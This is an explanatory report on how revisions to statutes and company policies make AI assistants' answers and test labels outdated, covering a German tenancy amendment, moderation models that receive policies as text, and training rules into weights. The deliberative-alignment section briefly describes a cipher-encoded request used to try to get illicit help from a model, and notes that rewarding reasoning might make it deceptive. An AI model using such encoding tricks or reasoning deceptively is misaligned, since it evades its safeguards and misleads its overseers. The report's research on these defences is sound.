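# How changes in law and policy alter what counts as correct behaviour for AI assistants

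## How a rule change makes a correct answer wrong

AI assistants, meaning chat systems and agents built on large language models, answer questions about rules and also work under them. A rule here is any norm that decides whether an answer or action is right: a statute, a regulation, a regulator's interpretation, a professional guideline, or a policy (a company's written instructions for its own system). Legislators, regulators and companies keep revising these rules, so an assistant's answer to the same question can become wrong even though the assistant hasn't changed. Users then get outdated advice, and testers' answer keys go out of date too.

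An amendment to German tenancy law changed whether a tenant can object to a termination by email. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models handle amended German statutes, includes a test question about a tenant who receives a notice of termination on 10 February 2025 and cannot find another flat. On 20 February the tenant emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship, and the landlord replies that an objection has to arrive as a letter signed by hand. The reference answer is that the email suffices. Section 574b of the Civil Code requires "text form", which means a legible declaration on a durable medium that names its author. If the tenant had sent the same email in December 2024, the landlord would have been right, because the section then required written form, which needs a handwritten signature.

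The amendment is one line in a long act on cutting red tape, printed in Germany's federal law gazette on 29 October 2024 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). In section 574b, which covers a tenant's objection to a termination notice, it replaces "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form, which includes email). The legal publisher Haufe gives 1 January 2025 as the start of the looser requirement. The act did not change the neighbouring section on the termination notice, which requires written form, and *Basics of German Residential Tenancy Law*, a guide by lawyers, explains that an email does not meet that requirement. So a tenant may now object by email, but a landlord still cannot give notice that way. An assistant that has learned only that tenancy letters can now be sent by email will wrongly apply this to the landlord's notice.

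A test set is a collection of such cases with reference answers, called labels. The effective date is the day a version of a rule starts to apply, here 1 January 2025. The fact date is the day the events in the case happened, here 20 February 2025, and it often determines which version of the rule governs. Suppose a test case asks whether a tenant can object to a termination by email, without giving any dates. Someone writing that case in 2023 would have labelled it "no". On 1 January 2025 the correct label became "yes", a change called a label flip. If nobody edits the test set, the "no" becomes a stale label, and an assistant that applies the new rule loses a mark while one that still applies the old rule gains it.

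The date of the facts does not always determine which rule applies. Under the same act, commercial leases that began before 2025 keep the old form rule through 1 January 2026, unless the parties amend the lease sooner. The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the act as passed, also cuts how long businesses must keep VAT invoices from ten years to eight. The shorter period generally applies to older invoices too, if the old period had not yet run out. The act's provisions take effect on different dates from January 2024 to January 2030, so giving the whole reform one date would mislabel many cases.

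### Three forms of distribution shift

Machine learning has a general term for a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use: distribution shift. Write x for the input (a question with its facts) and y for the correct output. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer given the input x. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students have learned, sorts shifts by the factor that moves:

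- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Users ask different questions, but each question keeps its answer.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Some answers become more common, while the cases behind each answer look as they did before.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes and p(x) stays the same. The same question has a new answer.

The tenancy case is most obviously a concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates concept shift with domains whose classes depend on a frame of reference. "Valid objection" is such a class, because an email is valid only relative to the code in force.

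A new law rarely changes only the correct answer to an existing question. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 tenants object in a given month, 60 by signed letter and 40 by email, and that validity depends only on the form of the objection. The old law makes only the 60 letters valid, while the new one makes all 100 objections valid. The probability that an emailed objection is valid has gone from 0 to 1, and the share of "valid" among all correct answers has gone from 0.6 to 1. As tenants learn about the change, more of them use email, and a year later 80 in 100 do. Some also ask whether a chat message counts as text form, which few tenants had reason to ask before.

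An assistant that kept applying the old rule would have been right in all 100 cases in December 2024, 60 a month later and 20 the year after. The law caused the first 40 points of that fall, and the tenants' response to it caused the other 40. An evaluator who corrected the labels but reused the old mix of questions would report 60% and miss the second drop. If the evaluator corrected neither, the outdated assistant would score 100% and an adapted one 60%.

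None of the three definitions strictly fits this example, because each holds fixed something that has changed. Even p(x | y) is different, since valid objections used to be letters only and now include emails. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) uses "full concept drift" for situations in which p(x) and p(y | x) both change over time. A new law probably causes both changes in most cases. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a question whose correct answer has flipped needs a new label, while a new kind of question needs a new test case.

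### Hidden context

One reason an input can have two correct answers is that it is incomplete. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied learning problems in which the right answer depends on something the learner does not observe. "Mild weather", for example, means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. A more practical example was a program that learned to move work from overloaded computers to idle ones. Its inputs were queue lengths, but whether a given length amounted to overload depended on the mix of jobs, which was not among the inputs. When the mix changed, the same queue lengths called for a different decision.

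Widmer and Kubat built learners that had to infer such changes from their own performance. The basic design kept a window of recent examples and discarded older ones. A later version shrank the window when accuracy dropped, and another stored old descriptions in case an earlier context came back.

With a statute, the context is the version of the rule, which is public. The Bundestag passed the German act on 26 September 2024, the gazette printed it a month later, and the new form rule took effect nine weeks after that. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of decision algorithms for public agencies, notes that drift caused by statutory revisions in general can be known in advance, whereas the methods it reviewed only reacted to drift. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) bases a method on this advance notice.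 It uses the term "rule-induced concept shift" for cases where a stored record's correct label changes only because the definition was revised, and argues that waiting for prediction errors to reveal a known revision wastes information.

The sliding window also suits law badly because it discards old examples that can still be correct. The old section 574b still governs the December 2024 email, no matter when somebody asks about it.

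The idea is easy to write down. Let r stand for the rule version. If r is missing from the input, then

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(y | x, r) p(r | x)

where p(r | x) is the share of cases like x that fall under version r. For current cases in 2024 all the weight lay on the old version of section 574b, and in 2025 all of it lay on the new one. That is why p(y | x) moved. The term p(y | x, r) never moved: an email fails under the old version and suffices under the new one, and both statements remain true for good. Put r into the input, for instance by placing the governing text of the section next to the question, and the concept shift is gone. What remains is a change in the distribution of the pair (x, r), in other words a covariate shift. Giving only the fact date goes part of the way, since the date usually fixes r, but only for a system that can get from dates to versions.

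Including the rule text in the input helps, but the benefit is easy to overrate. Covariate shift is mild when the new inputs resemble the old ones. When a rule version postdates the training data, the model has had no worked examples from which to learn p(y | x, r) at the new r, even if the law fixes that function. The result then depends on whether the model can apply an unfamiliar text instead of falling back on the answer that usually went with the question. The text must also be complete. Section 574b, for example, requires text form but doesn't define the term, which is defined in section 126b.

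### Threshold, scope and structure

Lamaakal treats a rule as a program Q that takes a record z and returns its label. When the version at time t gives way to the next, the affected set is

{ z : Qₜ(z) ≠ Qₜ₊₁(z) }

that is, the records on which the two programs disagree. The size of the edit tells you little about the size of this set. One word in section 574b flipped the answer for every emailed objection. The same act added a paragraph that gives tenants a right to inspect the receipts behind their landlord's accounts, and there the basic answer did not change at all, because lawyers had already derived that right from another section, as the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) notes. Prior and colleagues reserve the word "substantive" for changes to things like rights, duties, deadlines or amounts, as opposed to editorial edits. A comparison of texts alone cannot make that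 distinction.

It helps to separate changes of threshold, scope and structure, and the German act has examples of each.

When a rule change moves a threshold, the correct answer can change only for cases between the old and new values. The act, for example, raised a limit in the VAT statute from 7,500 to 9,000 euros. Lamaakal describes a monitoring rule that flags transactions above 5,000 and later those above 3,000, so only the transactions in between need rechecking. These cases are easy to locate, but a test set that includes none of them will show no change.

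A change of scope alters who or what a rule covers. Since 1 January 2025, only foreign guests at German hotels have had to sign a registration form, because the Bundestag inserted one adjective into the law. The correct answer to whether a guest must sign therefore changed only for German guests.

A structural change replaces the conditions themselves or adds new categories. Under the new act, a public auction may be held on site, online or both. The public notice for an online or mixed auction must include access data, which older case files have no entry for. Henderson and colleagues call this kind of change "feature shift". In their example, amendments to US food safety law require firms to report new information, and a model trained on the old inspection records may not be defined on the new ones.

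Relabelling old cases after a rule change can require information that nobody recorded. Suppose a fraud rule used to flag any transaction that was foreign or above 5,000, and now flags transactions above a lower amount if the device is also mismatched. If the device wasn't recorded, a program can't compute the new label, so a person has to find out whether the device matched or drop the case.

Whether a rule change affects a test case also depends on the exact question. If a rule requires both P₁ and P₂, and P₁ is false, revising P₂ doesn't change the result. In tenancy law, for example, a termination that the landlord sent by email is void, so the tenancy continues and the tenant doesn't need to object in any form (Haufe states this last step explicitly). The January 2025 change therefore reversed the answer to "was the objection valid in form?" but not to "must this tenant move out because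 of the notice?"

### Old and new figures in circulation

Unlike a statute book, most text does not mark which version of the law it describes, so an AI assistant may give an answer that was correct only under the old rules. For example, Congress changed many US tax deductions in a 2025 act, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", and CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* reports experts' warnings that chatbots may leave those changes out. In polling by the software company Adobe, about 26% said they were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

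Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, told CBS News that the tax authority's site must hold information that was true in 2020 as well as information that is true for 2025. The 2020 pages are still correct for that year, and anyone in a dispute over a 2020 return needs them, but a model can give a wrong answer if it uses them for a question about 2025. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, described how a model could also go wrong with a current, authoritative source. An official form carries the heading "No tax on overtime", and a model could read that literally and compute no tax on overtime pay at all, which is not what the law provides.

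Contribution limits for retirement accounts change regularly. According to Kiplinger's *How to Fact-Check AI Financial Advice in 7 Steps*, the limit for a 401(k), the usual workplace account, rose from $23,500 for 2025 to $24,500 for 2026, and the limit for an individual retirement account (IRA) rose from $7,000 to $7,500. Both IRA limits can be correct on the same day, because in February 2026 a saver could still contribute for 2025 under the old limit or for 2026 under the new one. The age at which retirees must start withdrawals has risen from 70½ to 72 and then to 73, and it will rise to 75 in 2033. All four ages appear online, mostly without a date.

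Kiplinger attributes the errors to chatbots not looking anything up and reproducing whichever figure was most common in their training text. Assistants with web search can now look figures up, but search does not remove the ambiguity, because an undated page is no clearer in search results than in training data. And when a long-standing figure is replaced, the old one initially appears in far more text than the new one.

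### Rules an assistant reports and rules that bind it

In the tenancy and tax examples, the assistant reports a rule that binds somebody else, but other rules bind the assistant itself. If a retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that still grants refunds on day 20 is acting wrongly, even though it has said nothing false about the law. So is a guard model (a model that decides whether content is allowed under a policy) that still blocks posts the platform now permits.

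The remedy for an outdated rule depends on whether the assistant is reporting the rule or bound by it. When it reports a rule, it has to work out from the user's facts which version applies, and that may be an old one. When a rule binds the assistant, the version that applies is usually the one in force when it acts, and the company that wrote the rule can give it the text directly. But an internal policy may never have been published, in which case the assistant cannot have learned it from training data, and the company can change it overnight, without the months of notice that a statute gives. The two cases also differ in who pays for a mistake, since a user who follows outdated tax advice pays the bill personally, whereas the retailer pays for its assistant's refunds.

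The same rule can determine both what an assistant should say and what it should do. At a German hotel with automated check-in, a German guest might ask the assistant whether she has to sign the registration form, and the assistant also decides whether to show her the form. Since January 2025 she has not had to sign one, so the assistant should tell her that and leave the form out of her check-in. A developer could easily update the assistant's answer but not the check-in process, or the reverse.

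Developers and researchers disagree about whether to train the rule into the model or supply it with each question as text that can be replaced. They also disagree about whether the written rule is the right standard, since an assistant can follow the current text exactly and still do something that the people who wrote it, or the people it affects, would call wrong.

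## The view that the rule should be kept outside the model

When the retailer cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, an employee can update the assistant by editing the number, provided the period is in a document that the assistant receives with every request. The next customer then gets the new rule. If the developer has instead trained the period into the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), there is no "30" to find and correct. The developer has to assemble examples that follow the new rule, train the model again, and check whether the training has changed anything else.

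*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) argues for keeping the rule outside the model in AI agents used for bank lending. The harness surrounds the model and consists of its instructions, the logic for calling tools and the order of steps. A bank supervisor who reviews a change expects a cause, a test result, an approver and a way to reverse it. An edit to the harness suits such a review because anyone can compare two versions, see which line differs and restore the earlier one. A weight update spreads through the model, and nobody can break it down into named changes. A developer can restore an old copy of the weights, but that also undoes everything else the model learned in the same round of training.

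Akhtyamov cautions that comparing versions shows only how the instructions changed. The same instructions can produce different decisions if the provider updates the hosted model or a tool returns different data. An agent with fixed weights also can't learn anything that instructions can't express.

Most experiments behind this view come from content moderation, where platforms revise their policies often and have many labelled posts. Developers there have tried storing the policy as written text and as a library of past decisions.

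### Policy supplied as text

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people train a conventional moderation classifier by labelling thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from what the examples have in common. Because the classifier never receives the policy itself, a new policy requires new labels and new training. The alternative is to give the model both the policy and the post at run time.

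Supplying a policy doesn't ensure that the model uses it. A language model has absorbed a general idea of what hate speech looks like, and that idea gives the right answer for most posts under most policies, so a model can ignore the supplied text (as later experiments show) and still score well. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a training method meant to make this shortcut fail. CoPE is a model with 9 billion parameters that takes any written policy and a piece of text and returns a single 1 or 0 for whether the policy covers the text. The team built its training data as follows:

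1. They wrote a moderately strict "seed" policy for each of seven areas, among them hate speech, self-harm and drug sales.
2. They removed ambiguities from it. A language model rewrote the policy in different words with the same meaning, and a moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed only the posts on which the labels differed, then clarified the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.
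3. They wrote four more versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and put these through the same process.
4. In some areas they also made three to five small variations of each version, for example by deleting one protected group from a hate-speech policy. One seed policy grew into roughly 15 to 25 policies this way.
5. They labelled the same posts under each policy and trained the model on triplets of policy, post and label.

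Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one post appears in the training data under five policies, two that forbid it and three that allow it. A model that uses only the post gives the same answer every time, so it gets at most three right. To get all five right, it has to use the policy text. In the notation used earlier, the data pair the same x with many rule versions r, which pushes the model to learn p(y | x, r) instead of an average over versions. The small variations matter because a model that learned only to tell strict policies from lenient ones would miss the deletion of a single group from a policy.

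The team tested CoPE on posts and policy variations held back from training. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that violate the policy, with recall, the share of violations the model flags. GPT-4o, the main comparison, is a much larger OpenAI model from 2024.

| Test | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Llama-3.1-8B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos benchmark | 84% | 84% | 74% |
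| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

On harassment, GPT-4o flagged nothing wrongly but missed 83% of the violations. CoPE was also weakest on harassment, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the data or the subject is the cause. The tables cover five of the seven areas.

These are good results for a small model, but they probably overstate how well it would handle a really new rule. The held-back policies were variations on the same seed policies, so CoPE had trained on stricter and looser versions of each one. The labels in the team's own test sets also came from the same process as the training labels. CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappeared on the outside benchmark.

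The method also needs policies that independent readers apply in the same way, and the team left out any criterion that depends on whether a claim is true or what an author intended. A 14-day refund limit would easily meet these requirements. The hardship a German tenant must show when objecting to a termination probably would not, and much of the law seems to require that kind of judgement rather than counting days.

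### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI applied the same idea to larger models that reason before they answer. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard with downloadable weights, in two sizes of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard is the public counterpart of OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which was trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks.

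OpenAI reports that this tool lets it revise a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product under a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns the actual risks. If the policy were trained into the model, each adjustment would require another round of training.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if its decision is right under all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, Safety Reasoner 52.2% and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. The larger safeguard model therefore made at least one wrong decision on more than half the items. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each item carried, but with five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% for each policy. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b,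 from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model, scored only 32.5%, so training can improve a model's ability to apply a supplied policy even when the policy stays outside the weights.

The report also contains a small example of how external rules help with outdated labels. OpenAI ran the models on a moderation test set from 2022, using its internal policies, and adapted one of them "to account for subsequent changes", presumably because the policy no longer matched the 2022 labels. When the rule is part of the input, an evaluator can supply the old version and keep using the old labels, which isn't possible with a classifier that has a single policy trained into it.

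OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the model's reasoning may contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so that reasoning is weak evidence of which rule the model applied.

The other limitation is the amount of computing required. In some launches OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning, and it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines. Those classifiers are trained in the conventional way, so if a revised policy covers a new kind of content, a classifier trained before the revision may never pass that content on.

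### Length and wording

The whole policy has to fit into the input each time. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the workable length at about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. For a million posts, the longer length adds up to about 10 billion tokens of policy and the shorter to about 500 million, although a system can avoid some of the computation by reusing its processing of identical text. Adding more policies to the same input also lowers accuracy slightly but meaningfully. The guide therefore suggests compressing each long policy to 300 to 600 tokens.

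Summarising a rule creates a second text that somebody has to maintain. If a bank's lawyers condense a 40-page regulation into 500 tokens, the model applies the summary, so an amendment to the regulation does not affect the model's behaviour until someone revises the summary. Copying a rule creates the same problem. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of safety policies that developers can use directly as prompts. This spreads a rule quickly, but a developer who has pasted in the text has to notice when OpenAI revises it.

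Wording is harder to manage than length. CoPE's labelling process worked because two phrasings with the same intended meaning produced different labels for some posts. Comparing the text of two policy versions therefore doesn't show which decisions will change, and an edit meant only to tidy a sentence can alter some of them. OpenAI's guide advises authors to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule prevails in a conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person. It also recommends testing a revised policy on sample content before using it. This advice is sensible, but it means that replacing a rule safely takes longer than editing the file.

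### A store of dated rules

One answer to the length problem is to retrieve only the rules that bear on the case. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, built such a system, ARIA, for the payment service TikTok Pay. Its task is to decide whether a new user is the same person as somebody on a watchlist. ARIA keeps rules and explanations from human experts in a store, where each entry has a timestamp and a status: valid, potentially outdated or superseded. When an expert supplies a new rule, a language model compares it with similar entries and changes their status where they conflict. For each case, ARIA ranks entries by

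score = status weight × recency × relevance

A superseded entry has weight 0, so it drops out.

The test used 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which only 156 were true matches. With up to 1,000 questions to experts, ARIA on the small model Qwen2.5-7B caught 84.0% of the matches and correctly cleared 78.0% of the rest. The same model, fine-tuned once before deployment on an equivalent amount of expert knowledge, reached 69.9% and 67.9%. ARIA could ask about difficult cases as they arrived, while the fine-tuned model got all its help in advance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping knowledge in a store rather than in weights. A narrower test is more informative about the store. When He and colleagues switched off the handling of conflicting entries, in a version using GPT-4o and 100 questions, the share of matches caught fell from 83.3% to 80.1%.

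The formula's recency factor scores newer rules higher, on the assumption that the newest rule is the one that matters. That suits a company deciding today whether to open an account. But the tenant's email of December 2024 falls under the old rule, and for cases like it a store of rules has to filter by the date of the facts. The recency factor also lowers the score of an old rule that nobody has changed because it is still right.

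### Policy held in precedents

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, that classifies a post by the labels moderators gave to similar posts. The system does not use the policy text to make the decision.

First, a model called NoteCap extracts a fixed set of fields from the post, including text in images and speech in videos: the topic, a subtopic, the type of expression, a summary of the central claim and typically six to eight original passages that might matter for moderation. The passages are included because a summary can lose the phrase that makes a post hostile. The team trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts to organise content, not to predict any policy's risk labels, and then froze it.

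Next, a second frozen model turns these fields into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar posts close together, and the system retrieves the 16 nearest cases from its library. Each case i has its own similarity threshold τᵢ. If sᵢ is its similarity to the new post, the case counts only when

sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

and the label with the most qualifying cases wins. Average similarity breaks ties. Cases whose hostility is only implied get higher thresholds, so that they affect only very similar posts. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

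To change the policy, moderators change labels in the library. Suppose nine of the 16 retrieved cases qualify, six labelled "medium risk" and three "safe", so the post counts as medium risk. A new exemption then covers four of the six. Once moderators relabel those four, the count is seven to two for "safe", and the same post counts as safe although no model or prompt has changed. If they find only one of the four, the count is five to four for "medium risk", and the post still counts as medium risk, as it did under the old rule.

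Because no policy text enters the decision, a policy's wording can't affect the outcome. The frozen extractor also makes decisions repeatable. With NoteCap as the extractor, each post's five nearest cases stayed the same over five runs on 5,000 posts. With the general model GPT-6.1-sol, they changed for 11.6% of the safe posts.

### A revision that changed 10,000 labels

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. The team then simulated a policy revision by having experts write four exemptions, which covered emotion without hostility (such as regret over a lost relationship), constructive views, legal or safety information not linked to current events, and factual accounts of one individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, always to a lower risk level, so the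 test covers only a loosening of policy.

The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels, and what the paper reports about each system after the revision.

| System | State after the revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Affected library cases relabelled | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with a case library) | Library editable, no relabelling reported | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
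| Fine-tuned model | No retraining reported | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Model with retrieved examples | Examples frozen by design | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Model with the policy in its prompt | No prompt update reported | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost between one and two points, and the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12. It matters a great deal whether the fine-tuned model was given the new labels, and a rough calculation suggests it was not. Suppose the model was right on 76.6% of posts, and equally often on the fifth whose labels changed. If the model wasn't updated, all its correct answers on that fifth became wrong, a loss of 15.3 points. Some of its old mistakes may have become right by chance, which would reduce the loss by at most 4.7 points. An unchanged model should therefore lose between 10.6 and 15.3 points, and this model's recall fell by 11.0. The same calculation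 for Class-RAG gives a loss between 11.4 and 15.7 points, and its recall fell by 12.5. Both results look like those of systems that never received the revision, although average recall is only a stand-in for accuracy here.

The experiment shows that relabelling a library is enough to move a system to a new policy with little loss. It didn't compare relabelling with retraining on the same new labels, so it doesn't show that relabelling is better. It also doesn't test supplying the policy as text. The prompted model received "policy information", but the exemption rules were used only to construct the test, so the model's prompt may never have included them.

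People also had to do the relabelling. In a real revision, according to Lu and colleagues, moderators would search the library with keywords and example posts, inspect the results, and correct labels and written reasons. The system keeps a history of the corrections. The library in the experiment held 40,000 of the 50,000 posts, so if the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of them were in it. At a minute each, 20 moderators would need almost seven hours to correct them. That is close to the promise of a new rule within a day, but this estimate leaves out quality checks and the posts that moderators inspect but don't change.

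A revision can expose other weaknesses in a library. Average F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0% when the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, so a rule about something new starts out weak. A written policy, by contrast, can cover a category before the first case occurs. F1 also dropped to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. A revision that moves many cases to "safe" pushes the library toward that imbalance, so moderators may have to add cases as well as relabel them. The frozen extractor is another limit. The third exemption depends on whether a post links legal information to current events, and if NoteCap's fields omit that link, the search can't tell apart two posts that now need different labels.

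### What regulators require when a system changes

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems a reason to care about how they make changes. A high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, has to go through a conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that it meets the act's requirements. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Point 23 of the Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

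Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Akhtyamov sees this as an advantage for external rules. A provider can list beforehand which parts of the harness may change, what may replace them and which test each replacement must pass, but it is much harder to specify in advance what retraining will do to a model's weights.

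The argument is plausible, but the act only partly supports it. Neither article distinguishes text from weights, so a provider that had planned and documented its retraining could make the same claim. In addition, the rule on predetermined changes applies to systems that keep learning, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An employee replacing a policy document isn't this kind of automatic adaptation, so the provider would have to rely on the general definition and argue that it had foreseen the change.

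The two articles don't make clear how specific the foresight has to be. A lender can predict that credit law will change and can document a procedure for replacing the rule text, but it can't predict what the new law will require, so planning the procedure may not count as planning the change. Lenders have some time to clarify this, since Akhtyamov gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duties for credit scoring start to apply, following the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

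US bank regulators have not settled whether a rule should be kept outside the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should test, monitor and document their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although the agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore does not cover a language model that applies a lending rule from a prompt, and it may not cover the same rule written as ordinary code. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers.

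Akhtyamov argues that this gap strengthens the case for confining changes to the harness, because versioned and tested edits resemble what supervisors already know how to review. That may make such a system easier to defend, but the exclusion applies whether an agent's rules are in a text file or in its weights. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies have committed to issuing a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

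## The view that the rule should be trained into the model

Training a rule into a model's weights makes the rule harder to inspect and reverse, but the policy document no longer has to be included in every request. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy text for commercial agents can already reach about 50,000 tokens. A document that long takes up much of the input, and some policies no longer fit.

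Retrieving only the relevant passage shortens the input, but the search can return the wrong one. If it returns the 2024 text of section 574b for an email sent in February 2025, a model that applies it faithfully will tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

A search also needs some clue in the question to find the relevant policy. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wrote to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, asking for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, recalled OpenAI's policy on helping people break the law, and refused. A search run on the scrambled text would probably have found no relevant policy.

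### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI trained o1 to recall its rules with a method it called deliberative alignment. The rules form a written specification, with a policy for each area such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. Each policy sets out when the model should comply, refuse or give a restricted answer, and style guidelines cover the wording of the reply. The training had four steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful received a request together with the relevant part of the specification. It wrote reasoning that cited the policy, and then an answer.
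2. A second model, the judge, also received the specification and scored each result several times. OpenAI used the lowest score, because any single reading can miss a fault, and kept the results that scored well.
3. OpenAI deleted the specification from the requests and trained the first model on what remained. The model now had to cite a policy that was no longer in front of it, so it learned to recall the text.
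4. In reinforcement learning, the judge rewarded answers that complied with the specification. It didn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning might have encouraged the model to make it deceptive.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues objected to putting every policy into every prompt because most requests are harmless and don't justify the delay, and because a model can overlook the relevant passage. They report that models trained on the specification followed it more reliably than models that received it at run time.

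On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers, o1 scored 0.88 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37. That gap combines the effects of the training and of reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o doesn't do. A comparison within the o-series is more informative. On following the style guidelines for self-harm, o1 scored 0.92, while o1-preview, which had the supervised training but not the judge's reward in step 4, scored 0.01. So learning to cite a specification may not be enough to make a model follow it, although the two models may differ in other ways.

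When OpenAI revises the specification, it can immediately put the new text in the prompts of the judge and the model that writes the examples, without needing people to write new answers. But the released model still has the old text trained into it until OpenAI generates new examples, filters them and trains again. Some training requests also carry a stored note on the ideal response, such as "refuse", which the judge receives as a hint. If the revision changes that response, the note is out of date and someone has to correct or remove it.

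### Policy internalisation

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to the kind of policy a company writes for its agents, and called it policy internalisation. They used invented policies so the models couldn't already know the rules. Their program, CC-Gen, generates a policy with a chosen number of tasks and a chosen depth of nested conditions. It also produces databases, tools, user requests and the correct sequence of actions for each request. Under a typical rule, the agent must take a number from a customer's record, average it with 26 and 96, and pass the result to a tool. The hardest policies used for training on nested conditions had five tasks with five such values each, and conditions nested three levels deep.

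The training had two stages. The first was continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every word of new material. To produce this material, a language model sorted the policy's statements into facts, rules of behaviour, and simple or complex conditions. It then wrote paraphrases and questions with answers for the facts, model responses for the rules of behaviour, and 5,000 worked scenarios for each conditional rule, so a policy with 25 conditional rules produced up to 125,000 scenarios. The second stage was fine-tuning on 1,000 to 30,000 complete solutions to user requests, including the reasoning and tool calls.

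In both stages, an identifier such as "#P12301" represented the policy. At run time the model receives only the identifier and has to recall the policy's contents, an approach that shortened the input by up to 97.3%. Each request still needs the right identifier, which Liu and colleagues expect a routing or retrieval system to choose. Choosing the wrong identifier would do the same harm as supplying the wrong page.

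The benefit of training depended on how well the model could already follow a policy in its prompt. Under the hardest policy, Qwen2.5-32B completed 1% of requests with the full text in its prompt and 85% after both stages of training. The stronger Qwen3-32B completed 53% with the text and 47% after training, or 58% when the fine-tuning used reasoning the model had written itself. On τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, the trained Qwen3-32B scored 28.7%, compared with 27.0% with the policy in the prompt, and its input was about a third shorter. The two scores are practically equal, since they are consistent with 33 and 31 successes out of 115 tasks.

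### The override test

Liu and colleagues then changed the rules after training. In the override test, they named the learned policy in the prompt, said that parts of it had changed and gave the new wording. In the substitution test, they put an entirely new policy in the prompt. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B under the hardest policy, with 30,000 solutions used for fine-tuning.

| Test | Untrained, policy in prompt | Fine-tuning only | Both stages |
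|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests completed | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Requests completed after an override | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Requests completed after a substitution | 53% | 0% | 5% |
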